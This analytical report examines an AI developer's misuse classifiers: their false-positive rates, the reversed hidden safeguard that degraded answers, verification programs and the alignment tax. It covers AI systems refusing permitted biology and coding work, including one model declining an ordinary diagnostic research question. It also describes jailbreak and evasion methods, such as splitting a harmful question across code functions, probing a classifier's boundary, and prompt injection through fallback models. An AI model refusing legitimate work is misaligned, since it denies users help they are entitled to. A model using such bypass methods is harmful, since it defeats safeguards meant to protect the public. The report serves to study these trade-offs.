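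Anthropic also published evidence of how well the cybersecurity classifiers worked. In tests of offensive hacking where flagged requests got no answer, Fable 5 made no progress on any task, though nobody was trying to get around the safeguards. An outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. A bug bounty ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, but UK AISI made progress toward one in a short testing period.

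Even if people needed only 333 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, the bounty would have had about a 5 percent chance (e<sup>−3</sup>) of turning up none in 1,000 hours. So the result rules out a system that is much easier to break than that, but not one that is slightly harder. Red-teamers had spent 1,736 hours on the narrower probe cascade of January 2026 and found one serious vulnerability. The two tests covered different fields and defined success differently, so we can't use them to rank the systems, and they give no evidence that the much broader blocking on Fable 5 made it harder to jailbreak.

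### Under 5 percent of sessions

Anthropic published the session figure on launch day and attributed it to "early data". The data presumably came from customers who tried the model before release. The early testers Anthropic names include Stripe, Cognition, Hebbia and IMC, software and finance firms with little reason to ask about viruses. Biology questions may have been more common once the public had access.

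If nearly every session with a biology question in that early sample triggered a fallback, and fewer than 5 percent of sessions triggered one for any reason, then fewer than about 5 percent of sessions included a biology question. Anthropic could therefore block almost all biology questions on Fable 5 and still report a low average, as the mixture formula allows.

The 5 percent figure for Fable 5 counts sessions, while the 0.05 percent that Cunningham and colleagues reported for Sonnet 4.5 counts queries, so the two figures don't show that Fable 5 blocked a hundred times as much. Converting one to the other requires the average number of queries per session and of fallbacks per affected session, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published either.

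Even after a conversion, the two figures would describe different things. The 0.05 percent is an estimate for one system that screens for help with CBRN weapons, while the 5 percent is an upper limit for a group of classifiers that also cover hacking and distillation. Anthropic also changed the classifiers several times after publishing the session figure, so that figure doesn't describe the later versions of Fable's safeguards.

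### Hidden safeguards on AI development

Fable 5 also had a safeguard for requests about developing frontier AI models, including requests about the infrastructure for training very large models and the design of AI chips. Anthropic was concerned about helping other developers build equally risky systems without comparable protections. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban has little effect on people willing to break it.

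At launch, when this safeguard fired, Fable 5 still answered, but the system made the answer less useful without telling the user. Goldman reports that Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card, along with an estimate that the safeguard would affect roughly 0.03 percent of traffic.

If that figure refers to requests, the safeguard would have affected about 300 in a million, fewer than the 500 that the probe cascade refused. Most critics objected to the secrecy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology policy, called the practice "secret sabotage" and argued that it supported people who regard AI safety as an excuse for monopoly. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, objected to losing access to a tool for his work without being told. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes the visible cybersecurity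 and biology filters as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's position, and the hidden safeguard as the damaging part.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, had a different objection. He argued that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while limiting what everyone else could do with it, so AI would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. A visible safeguard doesn't answer that objection, because outsiders still get less help than Anthropic's own researchers.

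Anthropic reversed its decision about a day after the launch. It apologized, said it had made the wrong tradeoff and announced that it would make the safeguard visible. According to the revised system card, the apps handle flagged requests about AI development the same way as flagged requests about biology or hacking, by falling back to an Opus model and showing a notice.

In the statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, the company justified the hidden version partly by saying it could be narrow and make few mistakes, because people can't probe it the way they can probe a visible one.

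It is plausible that a visible safeguard has to block more harmless requests than a hidden one. A user who asks for help with a training pipeline and gets a notice that the classifier has fired can delete phrases and retry until the notice stops appearing, which shows roughly where the boundary lies. To withstand this, the developer has to block requests well short of the content it wants to protect, including harmless ones. With a hidden safeguard, the user has to judge from the quality of each answer whether the classifier fired. That is slow and unreliable, so the developer can put the boundary closer to the protected content.

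But hiding the safeguard also makes its mistakes harder to find. A researcher who gets a deliberately weakened answer will probably assume that the model is bad at the task, and won't report a false positive. The 0.03 percent estimate covers how often the safeguard would act but not how often it would be wrong, and users couldn't help Anthropic measure its error rate.

A hidden mistake also tends to do more harm than a visible one, because a user who sees no notice may build on the poor answer instead of rewording the question or using another model. If, for illustration, a hidden mistake did five times as much harm, the visible safeguard could make almost five times as many mistakes and still do less harm overall. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said how many more false positives the visible version causes, so we can't tell whether it does less harm overall.

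### The suspension and the stricter cybersecurity classifier

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government applied export controls to it on June 12. The order required Anthropic to keep the model from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

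The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work within the safety margin.

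Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique anyway, working closely with the government. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes the new restrictions as a response to the government's concerns.

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also says the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase. The 99 percent is a true-positive rate for one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks others. Researchers at US CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Because that judgment covers both versions,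 we can't tell from it what the new classifier added.

The change looks like a poor trade for users, judging by Anthropic's own account of the technique. It blocked help that they could also get from Haiku 4.5, and it interrupted ordinary programming more often. The best argument for it is probably that the alternative was a longer suspension, which would have denied everyone the model. A minor jailbreak could also have led to a more serious one.

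Users seem to have noticed the effects of the added blocking. paddo (2026), in the software blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, recalls that many users thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it returned. The outside benchmark BridgeBench reran its tests and found that the model itself had not changed, but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Neither the complaints nor the rerun measures how often this happened in normal use, but they show that users may blame the model for what a classifier does, even when the fallbacks aren't secret.

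### The biology update

On August 7, Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier with a version retrained on more detailed rules. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. Users could expect far fewer fallbacks on questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5.

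Anthropic's statements allow only a rough estimate of how many biology requests are still blocked. If the first classifier blocked almost all of them, and the new one causes 85 percent fewer fallbacks on the same requests, then the new one blocks roughly 15 percent. For comparison, the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers added refusals on 3.4 percent of chemistry queries from WildChat.

The true share could be higher. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.1 described the 85 percent differently, as a cut in how often the safeguards fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. This excludes professional research, which the classifier still blocks by design. If the 85 percent applies only to elementary questions, and a tenth of biology requests are professional (an invented figure), then the classifier blocks 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 100, or about 24 percent of all biology requests.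 The estimate also assumes that the requests in Anthropic's tests resembled those at launch, but the mix may have changed by August if many people with biology questions had given up on Fable 5.

In a footnote to the August announcement, Anthropic also reported that fallbacks for all reasons combined fell by about 67 percent on Claude.ai, 55 percent on Cowork (an agent for office work), 17 percent on Claude Code (a coding agent) and 7 percent on the platform for software developers.

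If the update removed 85 percent of biology fallbacks and no others, dividing a product's total percentage drop in fallbacks by 0.85 gives biology's share of that product's fallbacks before the update. For Claude.ai, that share would be 67 / 0.85, or about 79 percent.

| Product | Fall in all fallbacks | Biology's share before | Biology's share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% | 36% |
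| Cowork | 55% | 65% | 22% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% | 4% |
| Developer platform | 7% | 8% | 1% |

The last column shows biology's share of the fallbacks that remained after the update. For every 100 fallbacks on Claude.ai before the update, about 12 biology fallbacks and 21 others remained, so biology's share fell to 12 in 33.

These shares are correct only if biology fallbacks fell by 85 percent on every product, which is probably not exactly true. Someone who asks Claude.ai about a rash should benefit more from the new rules than a company whose software sends drug-research questions through the developer platform. If the platform's biology fallbacks fell by only 40 percent, biology would have made up about 18 percent of its fallbacks instead of 8.

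The result for Claude.ai depends much less on the assumption. Biology fallbacks can't fall by more than 100 percent, so if other kinds of fallback stayed the same, biology made up at least 67 percent of the total there. About two-thirds of all fallbacks on Claude.ai in the weeks before the update were therefore ones that Anthropic could remove with new rules and retraining. They resulted from releasing the model early, not from a lasting conflict between helping biologists and stopping weapons developers.

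The update helped programmers much less. About four-fifths of the fallbacks on Claude Code had other causes, presumably mostly cybersecurity, and the July classifier had just added to those fallbacks. A reader who saw only the 85 percent figure would greatly overestimate the improvement for programmers.

The four percentages measure falls in fallbacks, not shares of traffic, so a product with a small fall may have started with few fallbacks or many. In the apps, a flagged request falls back automatically, but Anthropic's main interface for developers blocks it by default and returns a reason, unless the developer has set up a fallback. The 7 percent fall on the developer platform may therefore include requests that had been getting no answer.

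Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful requests and on dual-use research. It published no jailbreak results with the August update, so we can't tell how much the 85 percent change weakened security, if at all. Some of the change came from a smaller safety margin, which lets disguised requests through more easily unless the classifier has also become more accurate.

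### Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1, and Anthropic reported that its cybersecurity safeguards produced 60 percent fewer false positives. Part of the drop came from Anthropic newly allowing searches of source code for vulnerabilities, not from a more accurate classifier.

Anthropic says Claude Code users can expect around 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with the "previous safeguards on Fable 5". If that means the safeguards from July, when Anthropic had raised the level of interventions, the fall since the June launch is smaller than 60 percent. For example, if the July classifier increased interventions by half (an invented figure), a 60 percent cut would leave them 40 percent below their June level.

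A better test of accuracy is defensive work that the rules are supposed to allow, such as fixing known vulnerabilities or responding to an attack. Anthropic found in sampled traffic that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. So false positives may not keep falling from one model to the next, even as classifiers improve, because developers have more reason to block as models become more capable.

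Results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 suggest how often the older safeguards interrupted technical work unrelated to hacking. The benchmark has 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation, computational biology and formal proofs, and paddo points out that it isn't about cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent, although they are the same underlying model. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" intervened.

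If the 5.1-point gap is accurate, the safeguards intervened on at least 5 percent of the attempts. The real share was probably higher, because Opus 4.8 took over the flagged tasks and likely solved some of them. But each score has a standard error of about two points. If the two errors are independent, the gap is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of statistical significance. The evidence is somewhat stronger because both models attempted the same tasks. The tasks are also long and highly technical, so the rate doesn't show how often the safeguards intervene in ordinary programmers' work.

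According to paddo, the testing company Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours and 6,500 requests trying to get a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and never succeeded. It got four when it also used a second, weaker model. Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak at its highest severity level.

Broad blocking may also make some harmless users less secure. In one of Anthropic's tests, attackers tried prompt injection on Fable 5.1 with its production safeguards on. The classifiers passed 64 percent of the requests to a weaker model, and every successful attack came through that model. None came through the 2,826 answers from Fable 5.1. Someone whose ordinary coding session falls back to Opus 4.8 may therefore have an assistant that attackers can hijack more easily.

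paddo concludes from results like these that the fallback is the weakest part of the system. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the classifier decided which requests each model received. If it sent the most dangerous-looking ones to the weaker model, that model would suffer more successful attacks even if the two were equally robust. Anthropic makes a more modest version of the same point. It found Fable 5.1 with fallbacks slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1, because the weaker models answer some requests that Mythos would refuse.

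### Fable 5.2 and other developers

The latest version, Fable 5.2, came out on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the public model and expanded access programs for professionals. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a block rate for Fable 5.2. We can't calculate one from the earlier cuts in blocking, because they apply to different fields and products and the only starting figure is an upper limit, "under 5 percent of sessions".

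Axios reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, reserves unrestricted access to its most capable cybersecurity models for vetted users and partners. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published the share of ordinary production traffic that its misuse classifiers block or reroute, including the cybersecurity requests that OpenAI sends to weaker models. This doesn't mean that they block less than Anthropic. In the tests by Wintermute and colleagues, OpenAI's filter stopped GPT-5.5 on 40 percent of the biology tasks.

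## Which false positives a better classifier can remove

Anthropic removed about 85 percent of Fable 5's biology fallbacks within two months of launch, using new rules and a retrained classifier. If, as Anthropic states, the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use requests, then it got better at telling requests apart without any new information about the people making them. Results like this support the claim that classifiers block harmless requests because they fail to understand them, not because safety requires it.

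A classifier that interprets text more accurately can remove only some false positives. It can remove comprehension errors, where the text is enough to show that a request is harmless but the classifier blocks it anyway. For example, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, reports that Claude Opus refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a stretch of DNA *k* letters long) in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. More accurate interpretation cannot remove identical-text blocks, where a harmless person sends a request that a harmful person might have sent word for word.

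### Evidence that better classifiers make fewer comprehension errors

Sharma and colleagues defend a version of the capability claim for chemistry. They think their classifiers block so many of the graduate-level questions in GPQA mainly because the classifiers lack chemical knowledge.

To test this, they compared classifiers of five sizes by counting how many harmless exam questions each one flagged. They set each classifier's threshold so that it caught the same share of jailbreaks, which meant that none could flag fewer questions just by missing more jailbreaks. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of both the graduate-level questions and the easier ones in MMLU.

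However, the threshold in this test caught only 20 percent of jailbreaks, while the complete system stopped over 95 percent. A threshold that high flags an exam question only if it scores above about four-fifths of the attacks. Larger classifiers evidently make fewer of these gross errors. It is harder to separate a real chemist's question from a well-disguised attack when both get middling scores, and a test at 20 percent gives little evidence of whether larger classifiers do that better.

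In a second, somewhat more relevant experiment, Sharma and colleagues held false positives at fixed limits and found that larger classifiers caught more jailbreaks. Larger input classifiers also had a smaller gap between their detection rates for familiar and new attack styles. A developer can use such a gain to reduce false positives by raising the threshold until the classifier catches only as many attacks as before. We can't tell from the experiment how many harmless requests this would unblock.

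A bigger model isn't enough by itself. The researchers also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a classifier, with instructions and examples but no fine-tuning. It added more refusals on Claude.ai traffic and stopped fewer jailbreaks than the classifiers they had fine-tuned from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Training on thousands of harmful and harmless examples apparently helped more than greater general ability.

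The examples on the harmless side of that line are surprisingly important. Sharma and colleagues trained one set of classifiers with a fixed pool of harmless material, and another with the same pool plus examples written from the permitted half of the constitution. With the same limits on false positives, the added examples improved detection of jailbreaks by over 40 percent. It isn't clear whether they mean percentage points, but the gain is large either way. A classifier that had been catching half of the attacks would now catch over 90 percent if they do, and over 70 percent if they don't.

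The permitted list includes making a sandwich, ordering a product on Amazon, purifying natural gas and scaling up agricultural production. Several entries look like harmless counterparts of prohibited ones, such as acquiring, purifying or scaling up production of restricted chemicals. A classifier trained only on the prohibited entries could learn to treat the word "purify" as suspicious. Adding the permitted entries means it has to learn to distinguish requests by what is being purified.

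The researchers then removed the permitted topics one group at a time: harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics outside chemistry. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. In preliminary tests, the researchers also reduced false positives by finding topics that a classifier blocked too often, adding them to the permitted list and retraining.

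Some errors come from the model a developer starts with. Classifiers built on a base model, which has learned only to predict text, did better than those built on a model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. Sharma and colleagues suspect that this training leaves biases that conflict with the written rules. For example, the model may treat every discussion of explosives as harmful when the rules restrict only those related to chemical weapons.

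A few blocks come from a rule the developers wrote because they knew their classifier couldn't read some text. Under the published instructions, the classifier must flag any text so obscured that it has "no idea" what the text is about. A more capable classifier could decode a child's secret message about a birthday party and see that it is harmless. The developers could then drop or at least narrow the rule.

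Larger classifiers need more compute, but the cascade from January 2026 limits the increase because its slower classifier reads only about 5.5 percent of traffic. If the whole cascade adds about 0.8 percent to the cost of running the model, replacing the slower classifier with one that needs ten times the compute would raise that to about 8 percent. A developer can therefore reduce comprehension errors by using more computing power and research time, without weakening security. Until the better classifier exists, though, the developer still has to choose between blocking harmless people and letting more attacks through, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5.

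### When two people send the same words

Suppose *N* people send the same text, and a share *h* of them intend harm. A classifier that sees only the text must give all of them the same score, so it blocks all of them or none. Blocking stops *hN* harmful users and turns away (1 − *h*)*N* harmless ones.

Blocking at random doesn't help. If the system blocks each copy of the request with probability *q*, it stops a share *q* of both the harmful and the harmless users. It is also easy to beat by retrying, since at *q* = 0.5 someone who sends the request five times has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

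The best score any classifier could give this text is *h*, the true probability that the sender is harmful. A more capable classifier may estimate *h* more accurately, but it can't tell which senders are harmful. Statisticians call the remaining error irreducible because it comes from missing information.

Whether to block then depends on the stakes. Let *H* be the expected damage from answering one harmful user and *B* the loss from blocking one harmless user. Blocking does less damage overall when

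*hH* > (1 − *h*)*B*, or equivalently *H*/*B* > (1 − *h*)/*h*

Suppose 10,000 people ask which cells are best for growing a weakened virus, and ten of them want to make a weapon. Then *h* is 0.1 percent. Blocking the question stops those ten and turns away 9,990 harmless users, which is worthwhile only if *H* is more than 999 times *B*. If a block wastes one hour of a harmless user's time, answering a harmful user would have to cause expected damage equivalent to more than 999 hours of work, or about six months of one person's work.

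Even a very small added chance of a pandemic would outweigh that. But if the ten could find the same answer in a textbook, *H* would be close to zero and the block would achieve nothing. The classifier's accuracy isn't in the inequality and matters only for estimating *h*.

Besides live vaccines, Anthropic gives captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, as an example of work where intent is hard to read. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist or a poisoner could ask for help isolating these components, and both would need the same chemistry.

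Real requests are rarely the same word for word, and people reveal more about their purpose as a conversation continues. The pharmacologist will eventually ask about tablets, safe doses and clinical trials. But the poisoner might stop once the venom is purified, or ask about tablets as cover. Extra text separates the two only if the harmful user can't or won't imitate the harmless one, and anyone can type a sentence such as "I am authorized to do this".

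Still, what Anthropic calls dual-use covers whole subjects, such as virology, and so includes requests that a harmful person would be unlikely to send. In the protein-design tests by Weidener and colleagues, for example, a classifier that recognized the target proteins could often have told the harmless tasks from the dangerous ones. Some of the remaining blocking in professional biology is therefore probably also due to classifiers misunderstanding requests. Narrower rules and a more knowledgeable classifier could remove that part, though nobody has published how large it is.

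### Adding information about the sender

A system can treat two senders of the same text differently if it knows something else about them, such as their account history. A laboratory that has asked about vaccine production for two years is less likely to be building a weapon than someone who opened an account yesterday. Users don't have to apply for anything when a system relies on history, but new users have none, and a patient attacker can build up an innocent record or steal an account that has one.

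Verified identity is harder to fake. Suppose that of the 10,000 people asking about the virus, 4,000 harmless users and one harmful user pass a check:

| Group | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful share | Blocking is better if *H*/*B* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 9,990 | 10 | 0.10% | 999 |
| Verified | 4,000 | 1 | 0.025% | 4,000 |
| Unverified | 5,990 | 9 | 0.15% | 666 |

If answering a harmful user is 2,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one (a loss of *B*), a developer who can't tell the two groups apart should block everyone. With verification, the developer can answer the first group and block the second. This spares 4,000 harmless users but lets one harmful user through, and the total loss falls from 9,990*B* to 7,990*B*.

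The hypothetical harmful user among the verified users matters because credentials establish a person's identity but not their intent. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Verification can still deter harmful users, since the developer knows their names and can record what they ask.

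### Who can apply, and what it costs them

Anthropic's main use of this idea is the split between Fable and Mythos. For security work, the route to fewer blocks is the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its general models block most cybersecurity work, and it announces three tiers of access for professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page, sets out the terms:

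| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration tests, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
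| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers include Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. None is open to people on Claude's free plan, and none loosens the biology safeguards.

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic, an outside company, Persona, collects and holds both. Anthropic also normally requires participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse. An organization must register its legal details, use multi-factor authentication and replace its access keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, organizations can no longer use long-lived keys.

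Red Team Access requires much more, including background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. An in-house team has to document its employer's security program, for instance with a recognized audit certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It also has to show its own skill, for instance with professional certifications. Anthropic and the US government together review each organization for Specialized Access.

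Approval covers work on an organization's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients must apply again for each service, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Anthropic also warns approved users that classifiers will still sometimes block work their tier allows, so verification leaves some comprehension errors in place.

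Biologists have had less access. In late August, Anthropic said that it was setting up a program with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and that it had enrolled the first participants. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide by the software company IntuitionLabs, described the program as invite-only in early September. By November, scientists could apply to join.

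OpenAI asks biology program applicants for a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organization and a research purpose that fits the organization's mission. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI says it limits the program to selected institutions with service agreements and concedes that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

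Joining OpenAI's cybersecurity program also carries legal risk. If someone uses an organization's access in breach of the rules and a third party brings a claim as a result, the terms let OpenAI make the organization pay the costs, without the usual limits on a customer's liability. A three-person firm is less able than a large company to have lawyers assess that risk, and may decide not to apply.

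Neither company appears to have published how many people it has admitted to its biology program, and Anthropic gives no total for the Cyber Verification Program. The closest figure is for Project Glasswing, a separate program that gave organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for securing their systems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the project began with about 50 participants. Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026) puts the total after the expansion at roughly 200.

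OpenAI's cybersecurity program is probably larger. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that the company planned to scale it up to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, but these figures are not a count of actual participants. To know how many identical-text blocks such programs prevent, we would also need the number of people who were turned down, gave up or never applied.

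### Students, small laboratories and excluded countries

One objection to verification is that it shifts the burden of blocking to people who can't get verified instead of removing it, and the rules partly support this. A student can't meet OpenAI's biology requirements alone, because the applicant needs an organization and the authority to apply on its behalf. In cybersecurity, an individual can get Anthropic's Defense Access, which covers malware analysis, a task that models often refused in the student competition studied by Campbell and colleagues. But someone learning to write exploits has to belong to an approved organization.

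Applications also take more time per person at small organizations. If an application takes 40 hours, that is about half an hour per person for a team of 75 and 20 hours per person for a laboratory of two. Developers can reduce this burden. Anthropic lets a small security firm without the standard credentials qualify with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent client reference or similar document. In a grant program for rare disease research, Anthropic said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions.

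There is less evidence about excluded countries. yangmao-ai, a website that lists free AI offers, reports that residents of China and several other places can't get the free credits Anthropic gives to scientists. Those credits are separate from relaxed safeguards, and the help page for the Cyber Verification Program names no excluded countries. The US government helps review the most sensitive applications, which could still put foreign laboratories at a disadvantage. In June, US export controls briefly barred foreign nationals from Fable 5.

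Whether verification leaves unverified users worse off depends on whether the developer would otherwise have blocked them. Professional biology was already blocked for everyone on Fable 5, so admitting some biologists to Mythos took nothing from the rest. But suppose, in the example with 10,000 people, that answering a harmful user is only 800 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Without verification, the developer should answer everyone, because 800 is below the limit of 999. With verification, the unverified group has a higher share of harmful users, so its limit falls to 666 and the developer should block it. The total loss still falls, from 8,000*B* to 6,790*B*, but 5,990 harmless people lose an answer they would have had.

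There is no public evidence that a developer has tightened its general safeguards for this reason. But unverified scientists could get less help from Claude after September 2026, when Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5 because the model was more capable. bede.im describes a test in which the molecular biologist Joshua Quick asked several models to research a method for clearing human DNA out of patient samples so that laboratories can identify the microbes in them. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and Quick graded its report at 75 percent. Two Chinese models with downloadable weights, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each got 85 percent at their highest settings, and DeepSeek's answer cost five cents.

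This is one question with one judge, and the refusal was probably a comprehension error, since the request describes ordinary diagnostic work. But it shows that a blocked scientist can sometimes get an equally good answer elsewhere, as can anyone with worse intentions. In those cases, both *B* and *H* are small. Blocks take the most from both unverified scientists and attackers on work that only the strongest models can do.

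## Whether low refusal rates show that safety costs little

Some early writers on AI risk expected safety to take a lot of extra time and work. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that making an advanced AI safe requires extra code and testing and rules out some of the fastest methods. He expected a careful project to take at least 50 percent or two years longer, whichever was less, than one that cut every corner. One of his comparisons was NASA software, some of which had almost no bugs but cost about 100 times as much per line.

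Researchers call such costs an alignment tax. *The case for a negative alignment tax* defines it as the extra cost of building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the AI researcher Jan Leike divides it into three parts. A performance tax makes the model worse at something, a development tax takes money and staff time, and a time-to-deployment tax delays the release. Leike thought even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because many customers would eventually move to a rival.

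Compared with 10 percent, a classifier that refuses 0.05 percent of queries looks almost free. This suggests an argument with four premises:

1. Misuse classifiers give strong protection against jailbreaks.
2. They block less than 0.5 percent of production traffic, and later systems block about 0.05 percent.
3. The share of traffic they block measures how much help users lose.
4. These classifiers represent what safety requires.

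If all four are true, safety measures deprive users of very little help, and users hardly notice the loss. That wouldn't refute Yudkowsky, who was writing about development time.

### Strong protection with few blocks

The probe cascade that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic is the best evidence that a classifier can protect well while blocking little. It refused 0.05 percent of queries, and red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

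The main objection is that bounty participants aren't the most dangerous attackers. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for a closely related system, and UK AISI has since automated the search for them. Attackers also keep inventing methods. In further tests of its first classifiers, Anthropic found that an attacker could split a harmful question into innocent-looking functions scattered through a codebase, then tell the model to extract the question and answer it.

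A defender of the argument can reply that safeguards don't have to stop every attack. Anthropic thinks completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. Its stated goal is to make them require so much time and effort that it can detect attackers before they use a jailbreak at scale.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they help an attacker. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The technique that led to Fable 5's suspension in June would score low on the first criterion, since much weaker models could do the same things.

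By that standard, there is good evidence that classifiers protect against novices. The evidence is much weaker for well-funded experts with automated tools.

The low block rate is better established, at least for this one system. The rate may be much higher than average among chemists and biologists. That matters a great deal for judging whether the burden is fair, but it doesn't affect a conclusion about the average burden.

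A bigger problem is that the 0.05 percent figure is for CBRN weapons classifiers on one model. Fable 5's broader safeguards triggered in up to 5 percent of sessions. So a classifier can combine strong protection against novices with very little blocking, but this isn't true of misuse classifiers in general.

### From blocks to lost help

Because some blocks cost users far more than others, the share of requests blocked can't measure lost help by itself. The expected loss is

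expected loss = rate of blocks × value lost per block

with the value lost expressed as a share of what an average request or session is worth. Two hypothetical systems show why both factors matter:

| Hypothetical system | Rate of blocks | Value lost per block | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses some requests outright | 0.05% of requests | 100% | 0.05% |
| Sends some sessions to a model that gives 90 percent of the value | 5% of sessions | 10% | 0.5% |

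The fallback system interrupts 100 times as large a share of use, but users lose only ten times as much. Comparing only the block rates would exaggerate the difference in losses tenfold.

The table's figures hold only if blocked requests are worth as much as other requests. If the first system mostly refused questions from drug developers, and each question was worth ten times as much as the average request, its loss would also be 0.5 percent. If it mostly refused homework questions that a search engine could answer, the loss would be only the few minutes each student spent searching.

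A very low refusal rate makes a large average loss from blocked requests unlikely, even though the rate doesn't measure that loss directly. If a classifier refuses 0.05 percent of requests, users would lose 10 percent of the model's value only if the refused requests were, on average, 200 times as valuable as the average request. Some requests may be that valuable, but it is hard to believe that the typical blocked one is.

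The 90 percent in the second hypothetical is invented, and the true figure depends heavily on the task. Anthropic's published benchmark results for Fable 5.1 give a rough idea. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many academic subjects, Fable 5.1 scored 60.9 percent without tools and Opus 5, one of its fallback models, scored 56.6 percent. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific research, they scored 52.6 and 29.0 percent. If usefulness were proportional to score, Opus 5 would give 93 percent of Fable 5.1's value on the exam but only 55 percent on the research tasks. With fallbacks in 5 percent of sessions, the expected loss of value would be about 0.35 percent on the exam and 2.2 percent on the research tasks.

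Usefulness is probably not proportional to score. Half of a working analysis may be useless to a researcher, while either model can fully answer an easy question. Anthropic also ran Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, so Opus 5 completed any biology tasks that the safeguards caught, and the real gap between the two models in biology could be larger than the measured gap.

The loss per block can change even when the classifier doesn't. Fable 5 scored only 24.7 percent on the same research tasks, slightly below Opus 5 but within the margin of error. A user switched from Fable 5 to Opus 5 in August may have lost nothing on this kind of work. After Anthropic released the much stronger Fable 5.1 in September, the same fallback to Opus 5 meant a large drop in performance.

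### Costs that no refusal rate records

Even a perfect measure of what users lose to blocked requests would leave out the other downsides of safety measures. The classifiers behind the 0.05 percent figure cover only CBRN weapons. Developers also worry about cyberattacks, rivals copying their models, and models acting against instructions, and each of these risks needs its own precautions.

Some people lose out without ever triggering a classifier, such as biologists who take Anthropic's advice not to use Fable 5 for their research. The more completely a developer closes a model to a field, the fewer people from that field the model's block rate will include.

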